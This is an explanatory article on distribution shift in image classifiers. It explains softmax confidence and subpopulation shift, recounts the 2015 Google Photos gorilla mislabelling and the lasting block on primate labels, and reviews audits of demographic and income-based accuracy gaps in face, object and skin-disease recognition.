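# Distribution shift in image classifiers: unrepresentative training data, confident errors, and methods for detecting them

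## What does it mean for a classifier to meet images unlike those it was trained on?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as "dog", "truck" or "person". Developers gather many correctly labeled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers fit those examples, so nobody has to write rules for telling the categories apart. How well the program labels new pictures depends on how closely they resemble the examples. Researchers call the population of images behind the training examples, including how common each kind of image is, the training distribution. Any difference between that distribution and the images the classifier is used on is called distribution shift, or sometimes "distributional shift".

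In 2015, Google Photos, a service that stores and labels users' pictures, labelled two Black people as gorillas. A common explanation is that the training pictures under-represented people with dark skin. Judging that explanation, or any remedy, requires precise terms, because a picture can differ from the training images in several ways that call for different responses.

### From picture to probability

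A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from a computer vision course, gives the example of an 800 by 600 pixel image. Each pixel has three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one per colour channel, which makes 1.44 million numbers in total. If the picture shows a cat, moving the camera slightly changes all of these numbers but not the correct label, so the raw numbers are a poor basis for comparing pictures. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The later layers produce features, a shorter list of numbers that depend on patterns useful for separating the training categories. A final layer combines the features into one score for each label.

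Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here sₖ is the score for label k, n is the number of labels, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every term positive. Dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. An example in Stanford CS231n uses a picture of a cat and three possible labels. The correct label, "cat", scores 3.2, and the two wrong labels score 5.1 and −1.7. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. In this example, it outputs a wrong label with 87% confidence.

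Training reduces such mistakes by lowering a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It is 2.04 for the cat above, and it would be 0.01 if the network had assigned 99% to "cat". Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, in small steps that reduce the average loss over all the training examples.

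Softmax converts a classifier's scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across its list of labels, so a classifier for cats and dogs cannot output "neither" when the picture shows an airplane. Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, so adding 10 to each of them does not change the probabilities. Confidence therefore reflects only how the listed labels compare with one another, and a high value does not by itself mean that the picture resembles anything in the training set.

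### The assumption that links training to use

Training lowers a classifier's average loss on images that developers already have, but they want it to make few errors on new images. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that statisticians call the average loss on the training examples the empirical risk, and the expected loss over the whole population the risk. Developers hope that a classifier with low empirical risk will also have low risk.

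That hope is sound if the joint probability P(X, Y) of an image X and its correct label Y is the same in training and in use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) states this condition formally. When it holds, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the number of examples grows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption" and notes that developers often make it.

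Ordinary testing cannot reveal that a classifier will be used on images unlike those it was trained on. Developers usually set aside part of their collection before training and measure accuracy on that part, so any kind of picture missing from the collection is also missing from the test.

### Average error and the groups inside it

A classifier's error rate can change while the classifier stays exactly as it was. Suppose that its users fall into two groups, A and B. The average error is then a sum of group errors, each weighted by the group's share:

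average error = (share of A × error on A) + (share of B × error on B)

Suppose group A supplies 95% of the data and has an error rate of 2%, while group B supplies the remaining 5% and has an error rate of 20%. The average error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.9% + 1.0% = 2.9%. If the service expands into a region where B makes up 40% of users, the average becomes 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 20% = 1.2% + 8.0% = 9.2%, more than three times as high, even though the model hasn't changed.

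Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, use the same formula. Their example is a health-risk model trained on data from academic medical centres. Minority patients make up 10% of the training data, but 30% of patients in the region the model is meant for. They also state that the formula assumes only the groups' shares change, while the data within each group stay the same.

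The rise of 6.3 points in the worked example equals the change in B's share (35 points) multiplied by the gap between the two error rates (18 points). If the error rates on A and B had been equal, the expansion would not have changed the average error. With the actual error rates, a shift towards A would have lowered the average. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) contains a more general analysis, in which the effect depends on how far the shares move, how much the group errors differ, and the direction of the change.

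The error rate on group B's pictures, however, was 20% both before and after the service expanded. Before the expansion, group B already accounted for 1.0 of the 2.9 percentage points of overall error, about a third of all errors from a twentieth of the data, but the low average concealed this. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, warns that high overall performance can accompany poor results in rare subgroups.

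The same weights apply during training. Training minimises the average loss over all the training examples, so reducing group A's average loss by a given amount lowers the overall average nineteen times as much as the same reduction for group B. This is one reason the error on B might be high, but the group errors are inputs to the formula, so it cannot show what caused them.

Someone who knows only the average can predict very little about performance on a new population. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) shows how to compute the tightest possible limits on that performance from the old average and the group shares in both populations. By the same reasoning, if all the errors behind the 2.9% in the example were on B, the error on B would be 58% and the average would rise to 23.2% after the expansion. If they were all on A, the average would fall to 1.8%. A developer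 who had measured only the 2.9% could not tell where in this range the new average would be. Reporting the error separately for each group (disaggregated evaluation) removes the ambiguity as long as performance within each group holds steady.

### Covariate, subpopulation and semantic shift

The expansion in the example is a subpopulation shift, in which the same groups appear in training and in use but in different proportions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, includes a task in which a classifier identifies how land is used in satellite photographs, such as for a school or a shopping mall. The training set contains photographs from both the Americas and Africa, yet the classifier's accuracy was 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. The test photographs also come from later years than the training ones, which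 adds a separate difficulty. For a user whose photographs came mostly from Africa, average accuracy would be close to the lower figure.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes, while the probability of each label given an image, P(Y | X), stays the same. Tamang and colleagues describe a classifier whose training photographs show dogs on grass. It is then given a photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. "Dog" is still the correct label and still one of the classifier's options, but the patterns that went with dogs in training may be absent.

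Semantic shift occurs when a classifier receives images whose true class was not among its training labels. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox image shown to a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog".

These categories overlap. When groups look different from each other, changing their proportions also changes the overall mix of images, so a subpopulation shift is often a covariate shift too. Definitions also vary between sources. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift more broadly than above, as any change in the relation between images and labels. This includes what Dive into Deep Learning calls concept shift, a change in what the labels themselves mean. For example, the words for soft drinks differ across the United States.

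### A new class, or an unfamiliar member of an old one

The fox and the dog in the raincoat both look unlike the training pictures, but the classifier should handle them differently. None of the labels it can choose from is correct for the fox. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write that in such cases the model "has no hope of reaching a correct label", and the best outcome is a refusal or a warning. The correct label for the dog is on the list, and a better classifier would give it.

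A photograph of someone from an under-represented group is an unfamiliar example of a class the classifier has already learned. If the classifier's labels include "person", the correct label is available, whatever the person's skin colour. Rejecting the photograph as too unusual would prevent an insulting label, but the person would still go without a service that other users receive.

Yang and colleagues distinguish attribute imbalance, in which some kinds of images within a class are rare in the training data, from attribute generalization, in which they are missing from the training data and appear only once the classifier is in use. The two can be hard to separate in practice. Koh and colleagues mention groups that are so rare in training that the usual categories fit them badly.

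Whether an image counts as foreign to a classifier also depends on what its developers have committed to handling. Hodge and colleagues describe a car built for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside its intended domain, but a rare European sign is inside it, so the car should read that sign even though the model may not have learned it from only a few training images. By this reasoning, a photo service open to everyone cannot treat some people as outside its domain.

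Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar images disagree about whether to flag unfamiliar members of known classes. *COOkeD* (2025) presents a detector that targets only new classes. It treats known classes with a changed appearance as ordinary inputs, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues for flagging some of these images, because artefacts can spoil a picture so badly that the prediction should be discarded. It also acknowledges that there is no universal definition of the boundary between images to flag and images to accept. If the image is of an unfamiliar face, a detector like the one in *COOkeD* should by design pass it to the classifier, while a detector that also targets changed appearance may reject it.

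### The problem as researchers posed it in 2016

A year after the Google Photos case, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out the research question in the form still used today. It listed five problems concerning accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour of machine learning systems, and one of them was robustness to distributional shift.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" starts with people who fly an airplane for the first time or travel to a country with a very different culture. They will make mistakes, and a key skill is to "recognize our own ignorance" instead of trusting old habits. Machine learning systems frequently fail to do this. The paper reports first-hand that speech recognisers trained only on clean recordings did very badly on noisy speech, yet assigned high confidence to their wrong answers. It stresses the danger of such errors going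 unnoticed. For example, a medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis with such confidence that nobody flags the case for a human to inspect.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers a model that is trained on a distribution p₀ and used on a distribution p\*, which may differ. Developers have plenty of labelled examples from p₀ but few or none from p\*. The paper's goal is a model that "often performs well" on p\* and "knows when it is performing badly", ideally so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. Both are possible when an image shows an unfamiliar member of a class the model has learned, though a correct classification is better than a warning. When the image belongs to a new class, the model can only warn that it may be wrong.

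No classifier can meet either demand under every possible shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which the images stay the same but all cats are now labeled "dogs" and all dogs "cats". Every answer the classifier gives is now wrong, and because the images haven't changed, it can't use them to detect the shift or to find the correct labels. We therefore have to assume something about how p₀ and p\* are related.

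Covariate shift is one such assumption. If it holds, developers can give each training image x the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that kinds of picture common in use count for more, and then estimate the model's performance on p\* or retrain it. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the estimate becomes very unstable unless the two distributions are close together. Reweighting cannot help with a kind of picture that had no chance of appearing in training, because p₀(x) is zero and the weight is infinite. They also objected that covariate shift is a strong assumption that developers cannot test without the correct labels for the new images, so a method that relies on it may fail silently too.

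This made a system's ability to estimate its own error valuable separately from its accuracy. They argued that even on inputs where a system cannot predict well, it might still be able to report that its error is large. As a trial project, they proposed a speech recogniser whose confidence would remain accurate on noisy and accented speech, even if its transcriptions did not. Speakers whose accent is rare in the recordings correspond to an under-represented group in an image dataset.

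Statisticians had studied outliers for decades, and the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues drew on earlier work in change detection, anomaly detection and transfer learning. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe that paper as the call to action for deep learning. Shortly after it, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed softmax confidence as a simple baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and many other methods followed.

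A classifier that "often performs well" on p\* can still do badly on one group. The classifier in the example has an average error of 9.2% on p\*, but it fails on one in five pictures from group B. For subpopulation shift, Koh and colleagues and Yang and colleagues therefore judge a classifier by its error on the group where it does worst. By that measure, the example classifier's error is 20% both before and after the expansion.

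## What happened when Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas?

Judging a classifier by the group it does worst on requires an error rate for each group. No such figures are public for the 2015 version of Google Photos. One user found the failure in his own photo library, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from his tweets, a Google engineer's replies and later reporting.

### From launch to apology

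Google presented Photos at its developer conference in May 2015. Executives showed that the app could recognise landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower and find things as specific as a dog breed (The New York Times, 2015). The app also automatically sorted each user's pictures into labelled groups.

On the evening of Sunday, 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, was scrolling through his photos when he noticed these groups. He recalled the evening in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). The software had correctly identified his brother's graduation, but it had put a series of concert photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, under "gorilla". He posted a screenshot on Twitter. According to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, the other groups in the screenshot, including airplanes, skyscrapers and bikes, seemed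 to be right. The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (2021) puts the number of mislabelled photos at 80.

Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* (2015) reproduces the exchange that followed and dates the tweets 29 June, probably because of a time-zone difference. Alciné asked what kind of sample images Google had collected to get such a result, and added that the app was making the mistake only with photos of him and this friend. Within about two hours, Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social products, asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account.

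Google's first fix was incomplete. Alciné reported that two photos still came up when he searched for "gorilla" or "gorillas". Zunger replied that the app should no longer create groups with that label, but that searches could still return photos in which the software had failed to detect a face.

This reply is one of the few technical details Google gave. It suggests that the first fix withheld the label wherever a separate face detector found a face, so it would have failed on any picture where the detector missed the face. If the detector also had trouble with dark skin, the fix would have failed most often for the people it was supposed to protect.

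Google then decided not to tag any photo as "gorilla", according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015). WNYC reported that the company resolved the matter within 14 hours of Alciné's tweet. The New York Times at the time described the removal, which covered both the label and the ability to search for gorillas, as temporary. A Google spokeswoman, Katie Watson, said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry that this happened".

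### Why this was worse than calling a dog a horse

The app made many other mistakes, such as confusing dogs with horses and clocks with hubcaps, and labelling a New York Times reporter's picture of a friend's bloody elbow "food". In PetaPixel's *Google Apologizes After Photos App Autotags Black People as ‘Gorillas’* (2015), Zunger called the gorilla label "ordinary machine learning trouble" that was "particularly bad" because of the history of racism. He said labelling white people as lemurs would not have mattered much.

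Alciné told WNYC that, going back to slavery, people had compared Black people to apes to describe them as creatures. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril traces the idea through 18th- and 19th-century scholars. Some of them, such as Christoph Meiners and Louis Agassiz, claimed that non-white people had a separate origin. Organisers of "ethnographic exhibitions" displayed people behind fences or alongside animals, and the last such event in Europe took place in France in 1994.

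When a classifier is trained on a picture of a person, the usual loss depends only on the probability it gives the correct label, so the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "gorilla" or to "statue". Developers can set higher penalties for particular confusions, but they have to think of them first. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told WNYC that people would need to explain specific mistakes to the machine using thousands or millions of examples, and he expected some errors to remain even then.

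### What could have caused it

The most direct evidence about the cause comes from two former Google employees who had worked on the technology. They told The New York Times that the company had not put enough photos of Black people into its training collection, so the system confused darker-skinned people with gorillas (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023).

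The two were in a position to know, but they spoke anonymously and eight years after the event. The article gives no figure for the share of Black people in the collection and reports no experiment in which Google added photos and the error went away. Google's statements fit the explanation without confirming it. A spokesman, Michael Marconi, said the company had since improved its technology partly by "diversifying our image datasets".

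A classifier trained on too few pictures of a group would make more errors on that group, but it wouldn't fail on every picture of its members. Alciné's library fits that pattern, because the errors affected only his photos with one friend. If all 80 of those photos came from the concert, they showed the same two faces in similar light, so a classifier that failed on one would probably fail on many of the others. The errors would then be closer to one repeated failure than to 80 independent ones. Something about those particular pictures may also have contributed.

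Zunger's remarks in 2015 suggest problems with both the photos and the software. In The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015), he cites obscured faces and the "different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting". He said Google had once tagged people of all races as dogs for similar reasons. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* adds low picture resolution to his list. He also included "better recognition of dark-skinned faces" among the longer-term fixes, which implies that the software was weaker on them.

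These explanations are compatible. More training photos of dark-skinned people in dim light might have taught the network features that work in such conditions, but they would have helped less if the camera had not recorded the detail that distinguishes a face.

Kayser-Bril describes a more controlled comparison from 2021, made after a lawyer in Berlin found pictures of Black people under "Animal" on his iPhone. AlgorithmWatch ran an image with dark-skinned characters and a slightly modified version through Apple's software and Google Vision, Google's online image-labelling service. Apple's software labelled both versions "People" but added "Animals" only to the version with darker skin, and Google Vision added "Mammals" only to that version. When AlgorithmWatch tried other cartoon characters in Google Vision, placing a dark overlay on the skin changed a human label to an animal one in most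 cases.

Because the overlay left the drawings otherwise unchanged, skin tone very probably caused the new labels. But the test used cartoons and a different Google product six years later, so it is weak evidence about photographs in 2015. A white colleague at AlgorithmWatch had also seen her children labelled "Animal" on an Apple device.

Kayser-Bril lists other possible causes besides unbalanced data. The people who tagged the training images may have used racist labels on purpose, or the engineers may not have optimised their models for fairness. Kayser-Bril concludes that nobody outside the companies can identify the precise causes without an independent audit.

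The former employees said another reason Google did not catch the error before launch was that it had not asked enough employees to test the feature. Employees' own photo libraries could have contained kinds of pictures missing from Google's collection. In HuffPost's *Google Apologizes For Tagging Photos Of Black People As ‘Gorillas'* (2015), Alciné said a diverse testing team could have found the problem by trying the app on themselves.

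The number of testers mattered because only 2% of Google's employees were Black in 2015, according to USA Today. If Google had picked 50 testers at random from its workforce, the chance that none of them were Black would have been 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Even a Black tester would have noticed the error only if their library contained a photo that triggered it.

Shortly after the incident, Google said it was trying to find out how the error had happened. No technical post-mortem appears to be public, so the exact cause remains unknown.

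The classifier's confidence on Alciné's photos is also unknown. Users saw the word "gorilla" with no sign of doubt, but the score behind it may have been 99% or barely high enough to trigger the tag. The score may not have been a softmax probability, since services that attach several tags to one picture often score each label separately.

If the classifier gave the "gorillas" label a low confidence score, Google could have prevented the label by requiring a higher score. A higher threshold does not prevent mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. Google later raised the threshold for another label, "gun". In 2020, AlgorithmWatch showed that Google's software labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", but labelled the same hand "tool" once a light overlay covered the skin. Google apologised and now shows "gun" only when the software's confidence score is high.

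### A temporary removal that lasted

More than two years after the incident, Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the app on 40,000 images that included many animals. Google Photos found pandas and poodles but returned "no results" for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon" and "orangutan" worked well. The app could also find capuchin monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey".

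A list of blocked words would produce this pattern. A classifier that could not recognise monkeys would have failed on capuchins whatever the user typed. Wired also uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas, and found some of them by searching for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". Google confirmed that it had censored "gorilla" in searches and image tags after the 2015 incident and was also blocking the other three words.

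In 2023, The New York Times repeated Wired's test with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but returned nothing for gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans, although the collection contained all of them. Searches for baboons and orangutans had worked in Wired's test, so Google had probably widened the block since then. With so few images, an ordinary recognition failure could explain one missing animal, but Marconi confirmed that Google prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape.

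Apple Photos behaved similarly. It found other animals but not most primates, and a search for "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the written word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. An iPhone user had already reported in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on Apple's support forum, that monkeys appeared under "animals" but not under "monkey", which also suggests a blocked word. Both companies' apps could find lemurs, which are primates but neither monkeys nor apes.

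The newspaper also tried Google Lens, which searches the web with a photo. Lens suggested a breed for a dog but did not name a gorilla, and instead displayed similar pictures, which were of other gorillas. The underlying model evidently grouped gorilla pictures together, but this does not show that it would never group a person with them. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could now distinguish primates from humans but did not want to risk their reputations on it.

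Google has since changed how search works in the app. In *Improved search in Google Photos*, Aspinall (2024) announced early access to Ask Photos, which lets users ask questions in ordinary language and uses Google's Gemini models. Google still calls the feature experimental on its help page, *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*.

There is little evidence on how this newer search treats primates. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos often struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A blocked word could cause this, but so could the generally poor search that the same users complained about. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated exhibit description, claims the block is still in place but describes no test.

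Google Photos still seems to filter some search words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports a user's complaint that searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing, even with Ask Photos switched off, while "hemp" brought up the expected pictures. The article does not cover primates, so the 2023 test is still the latest published one that describes its method.

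### The case for the block and the case against it

Marconi told The New York Times in 2023 that Google kept the block because the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group, had joined the company after the incident and worked with the Photos team. She had left Google by the time of the article but still defended removing the label "at least for a while". She weighed how rarely anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of repeating a racist stereotype. This comparison can justify withholding a label even when the classifier is fairly accurate.

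She also pointed out that with billions of users, a fault that affects one person in a billion will still appear. Shah puts the app's contents at trillions of files. If the classifier made this mistake on only one photo in a billion, it would still make 1,000 such errors in a trillion photos. Better training could make the mistake much rarer, but Google could hardly promise that it would never happen again.

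Critics objected that Google had hidden the fault. The New York Times described the block as an example of the industry's common habit of walling off malfunctioning features instead of fixing them. The newspaper noted that Google worked on the technology internally but never let users judge the results. Alciné said that he would "forever have no faith in this A.I." Ordóñez asked how people could trust the software in other situations.

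The strongest criticism of the block is that it prevents people outside Google from measuring how often the app would confuse a person with a gorilla, so they can't tell whether the original reason for the block still applies. Google could publish test results for different groups of people without restoring the label.

Blocking some animal names also doesn't help people whom the software mistakes for other animals. William Damien, a photographer, describes such a case in PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025). When he searched his iPhone for "dog" to find pictures of his wife's late pet, Apple Photos also returned a portrait of his grandmother Anna, a Black woman from Ghana. "Dog" can be an insult too, but it is one of the most useful words in a photo search, so blocking it would inconvenience users far more than blocking "gorilla".

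Damien had edited the black-and-white portrait to emphasise Anna's dark skin against her white shirt, and he suspects that this confused the software. The error affected only one of several pictures of her in the library. He could not mark the result as wrong in the app, so the portrait would keep appearing under "dog" unless he deleted it.

### Similar errors elsewhere

Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had made a similar error a few weeks before Google. PetaPixel's *Flickr Fixing ‘Racist’ Auto-Tagging Feature After Black Man Mislabeled ‘Ape’* (2015) reported that in May 2015 the site's new automatic tagging labelled a portrait of a Black man "ape" and "animal". Flickr appears to have removed the "ape" tag but left "animal". The Independent's *Flickr’s auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes* notes that a white woman had also been tagged "ape". Skin colour therefore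 cannot fully explain Flickr's errors, although two pictures are too few to show how often each group was affected.

Years after the 2015 incident, Google had a similar problem with its Nest home-security camera, which used AI to determine whether a person on the property was familiar. A person who worked at Google at the time told The New York Times that the camera had mistaken some Black people for animals. Google found the mistake in internal testing and fixed it before users had access to the product.

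Facebook's error stayed public for longer. In June 2020 the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, posted a video on Facebook showing Black men in confrontations with a white man and with police officers. Facebook's software showed some viewers a prompt asking whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reports that a former employee, Darci Groves, drew attention to the prompt in September 2021. A friend of hers had received it more than 14 months after the video was posted. Facebook called it an "unacceptable error", switched off its topic recommendation feature, and said it was investigating the cause.

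## How much worse do image systems perform on under-represented groups?

Users found the errors at Google, Flickr and Facebook by chance, so those cases don't show how often the systems failed for any group. Measuring a failure rate requires pictures of enough people from each group, a record of each person's group, and the correct answer for every picture. Public image collections from the 2010s rarely had all three, partly because some groups hardly appeared in them.

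### Who appears in the datasets

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two public benchmarks, or sets of test images. They classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale used by dermatologists, counting types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, even though its creators had aimed for geographic diversity. In Adience, a benchmark for gender and age classification, the figure was 86.2%. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of Adience and 4.4% of IJB-A, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong in IJB-A and still be 95.6% accurate.

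Widely used training collections are skewed by country. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) traced the countries of origin of pictures in two large collections, ImageNet and Open Images. Of the ImageNet pictures they could locate, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. In Open Images, the United States supplied 32%, China 1% and India 2%, while six countries in North America and Europe together supplied 60%.

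These percentages are rough, because the researchers could locate only about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, and a smaller share of ImageNet. Still, the missing locations are unlikely to explain the imbalance. India has roughly a sixth of the world's people, and about a fifth of the unlocated pictures would have to come from there for its share of Open Images to match.

Language is one source of the skew. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) points out that dataset builders usually searched the web for pictures tagged with words from an English list. When DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and in Hindi, the results looked clearly different. A search for "wedding" in English mostly misses Indian weddings, although the word has an exact Hindi translation.

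### Labelling a face as male or female

Buolamwini and Gebru built a benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned people made up 46.4% of the benchmark and women 44.6%. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through three commercial services that label a face as male or female. The table gives the percentage of each group that received the wrong label.

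| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of each service's errors. The portraits were easy to classify, with steady light and people facing the camera, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photos.

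The gap could reflect better photographs from the European parliaments than from the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits were sharp, consistently lit, and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The pattern was the same, with Microsoft's service mislabelling 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so a perfect score on them is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%, which would still leave a wide gap.

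Face++ did best on darker-skinned men, so skin tone alone does not explain the error rates in the table. A service that tends to label uncertain faces "male" will make few errors on men of any skin tone and many on women, and the company can change that tendency by moving a threshold. But this tendency would affect all women, so something else must explain why Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 6.0% of lighter-skinned women.

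Only IBM's service returned a confidence score with its label. The scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. The lower scores gave some warning, but a developer who accepted every label with a score above 0.7 would have missed nearly all of it.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The companies had not received the benchmark, so they could not have trained on its portraits.

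Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's service mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women, compared with 8.7% of people overall, and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%, compared with 6.6% overall. The gap had narrowed most at the companies whose errors the first audit had publicized, which suggests that they could have narrowed it earlier.

The re-audit left out any face that a service failed to detect. If a detector misses dark-skinned faces more often than light-skinned ones, which is plausible given Zunger's account of Google's first fix, the measured gap is too small because those misses are not counted as errors.

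More recent evidence comes from a related task, estimating age from faces. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both the average error and the differences between demographic groups were falling among the newest algorithms. This fits the improvement in gender labels, but a smaller gap in age estimates does not guarantee a smaller gap elsewhere.

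### Recognising the same object in rich and poor homes

A dataset can also under-represent people through their belongings. DeVries and colleagues used Dollar Street, a collection of photos that a team of photographers took in homes around the world to show how people live on different incomes. Their test covered 117 kinds of household item in 264 homes across 54 countries. In February 2019, they gave the photos to five commercial services and one publicly documented model, and counted an answer as correct if any of the top five labels matched the item.

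All six systems were less accurate on photos from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. For a photo of soap in a Nepali home, every system's first label was "food", and Microsoft's service added "cheese" and "bread".

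Shankar and colleagues found a similar problem with pictures of people. They asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web images of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled these men "chain mail", a kind of armour. In every case the researchers examined, the face was among the parts of the image that most influenced the label, which suggests that the embroidered clothing was not the only cause. A second classifier, trained on Open Images, gave the correct label a high probability for grooms in the United States and much more variable probabilities for grooms in Ethiopia and Pakistan.

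They published distributions of these probabilities, so their study gives no error rate to compare with the others. The study may also understate the problem, because the workers used web search and the researchers filtered other images with a classifier. Pictures that such tools could not recognise were therefore less likely to enter the test.

Part of the income gap comes from Dollar Street's labels. Some photos labeled "refrigerator" show pots that people use to keep food cool, so the correct answer "pot" counts as an error. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, estimated that the label did not match the object shown in 38% of images on average. They used language models to compare the two, so the figure is approximate.

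They then described each item by its function. For example, they called a straw mat labeled "bed" an object that provides a place to sleep. With these descriptions, the gap between rich and poor homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. The model had not changed, so the audit had measured both the model's weakness and the dataset's wording.

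Better descriptions cannot help a classifier if its fixed label list lacks the right word. Nwatu and colleagues searched the label lists of seven large datasets for the 100 rarest objects in their collection, such as the calabash. ImageNet's list of 1,000 classes contained 8 of them, and COCO's list of 80 contained 2. For people who own the missing objects, ordinary use of such a classifier involves semantic shift, because some of their photos will show objects outside its label list.

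The income gap has persisted across several generations of models. *STAMP* (2026) presents a score for predicting how accurate a model will be on unfamiliar data, and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street images from homes with monthly incomes between $210 and $1,841. Higher-ranked models were more accurate for every income group, but the gain in percentage points was larger for richer homes. Choosing a higher-ranked model would therefore improve accuracy for poorer homes but widen the gap.

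The score was less reliable for poorer homes. Its rank correlation with actual accuracy was 0.87 for high-income households and 0.78 for low-income ones (1 would mean it ranked the models in exactly the right order). A developer using it to choose a model would have somewhat weaker guidance for the households that the models already served worst.

### Skin disease and medical scans

In medicine, the same kind of gap can delay treatment. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou et al., 2022) used 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses to test three systems that distinguish malignant from benign skin conditions. All three did worse on the darkest skin types, V and VI, than on the lightest, I and II. Dermatologists who looked at the photographs also did worse on dark skin. This matters for training because many datasets take their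 labels from dermatologists' judgements of photographs.

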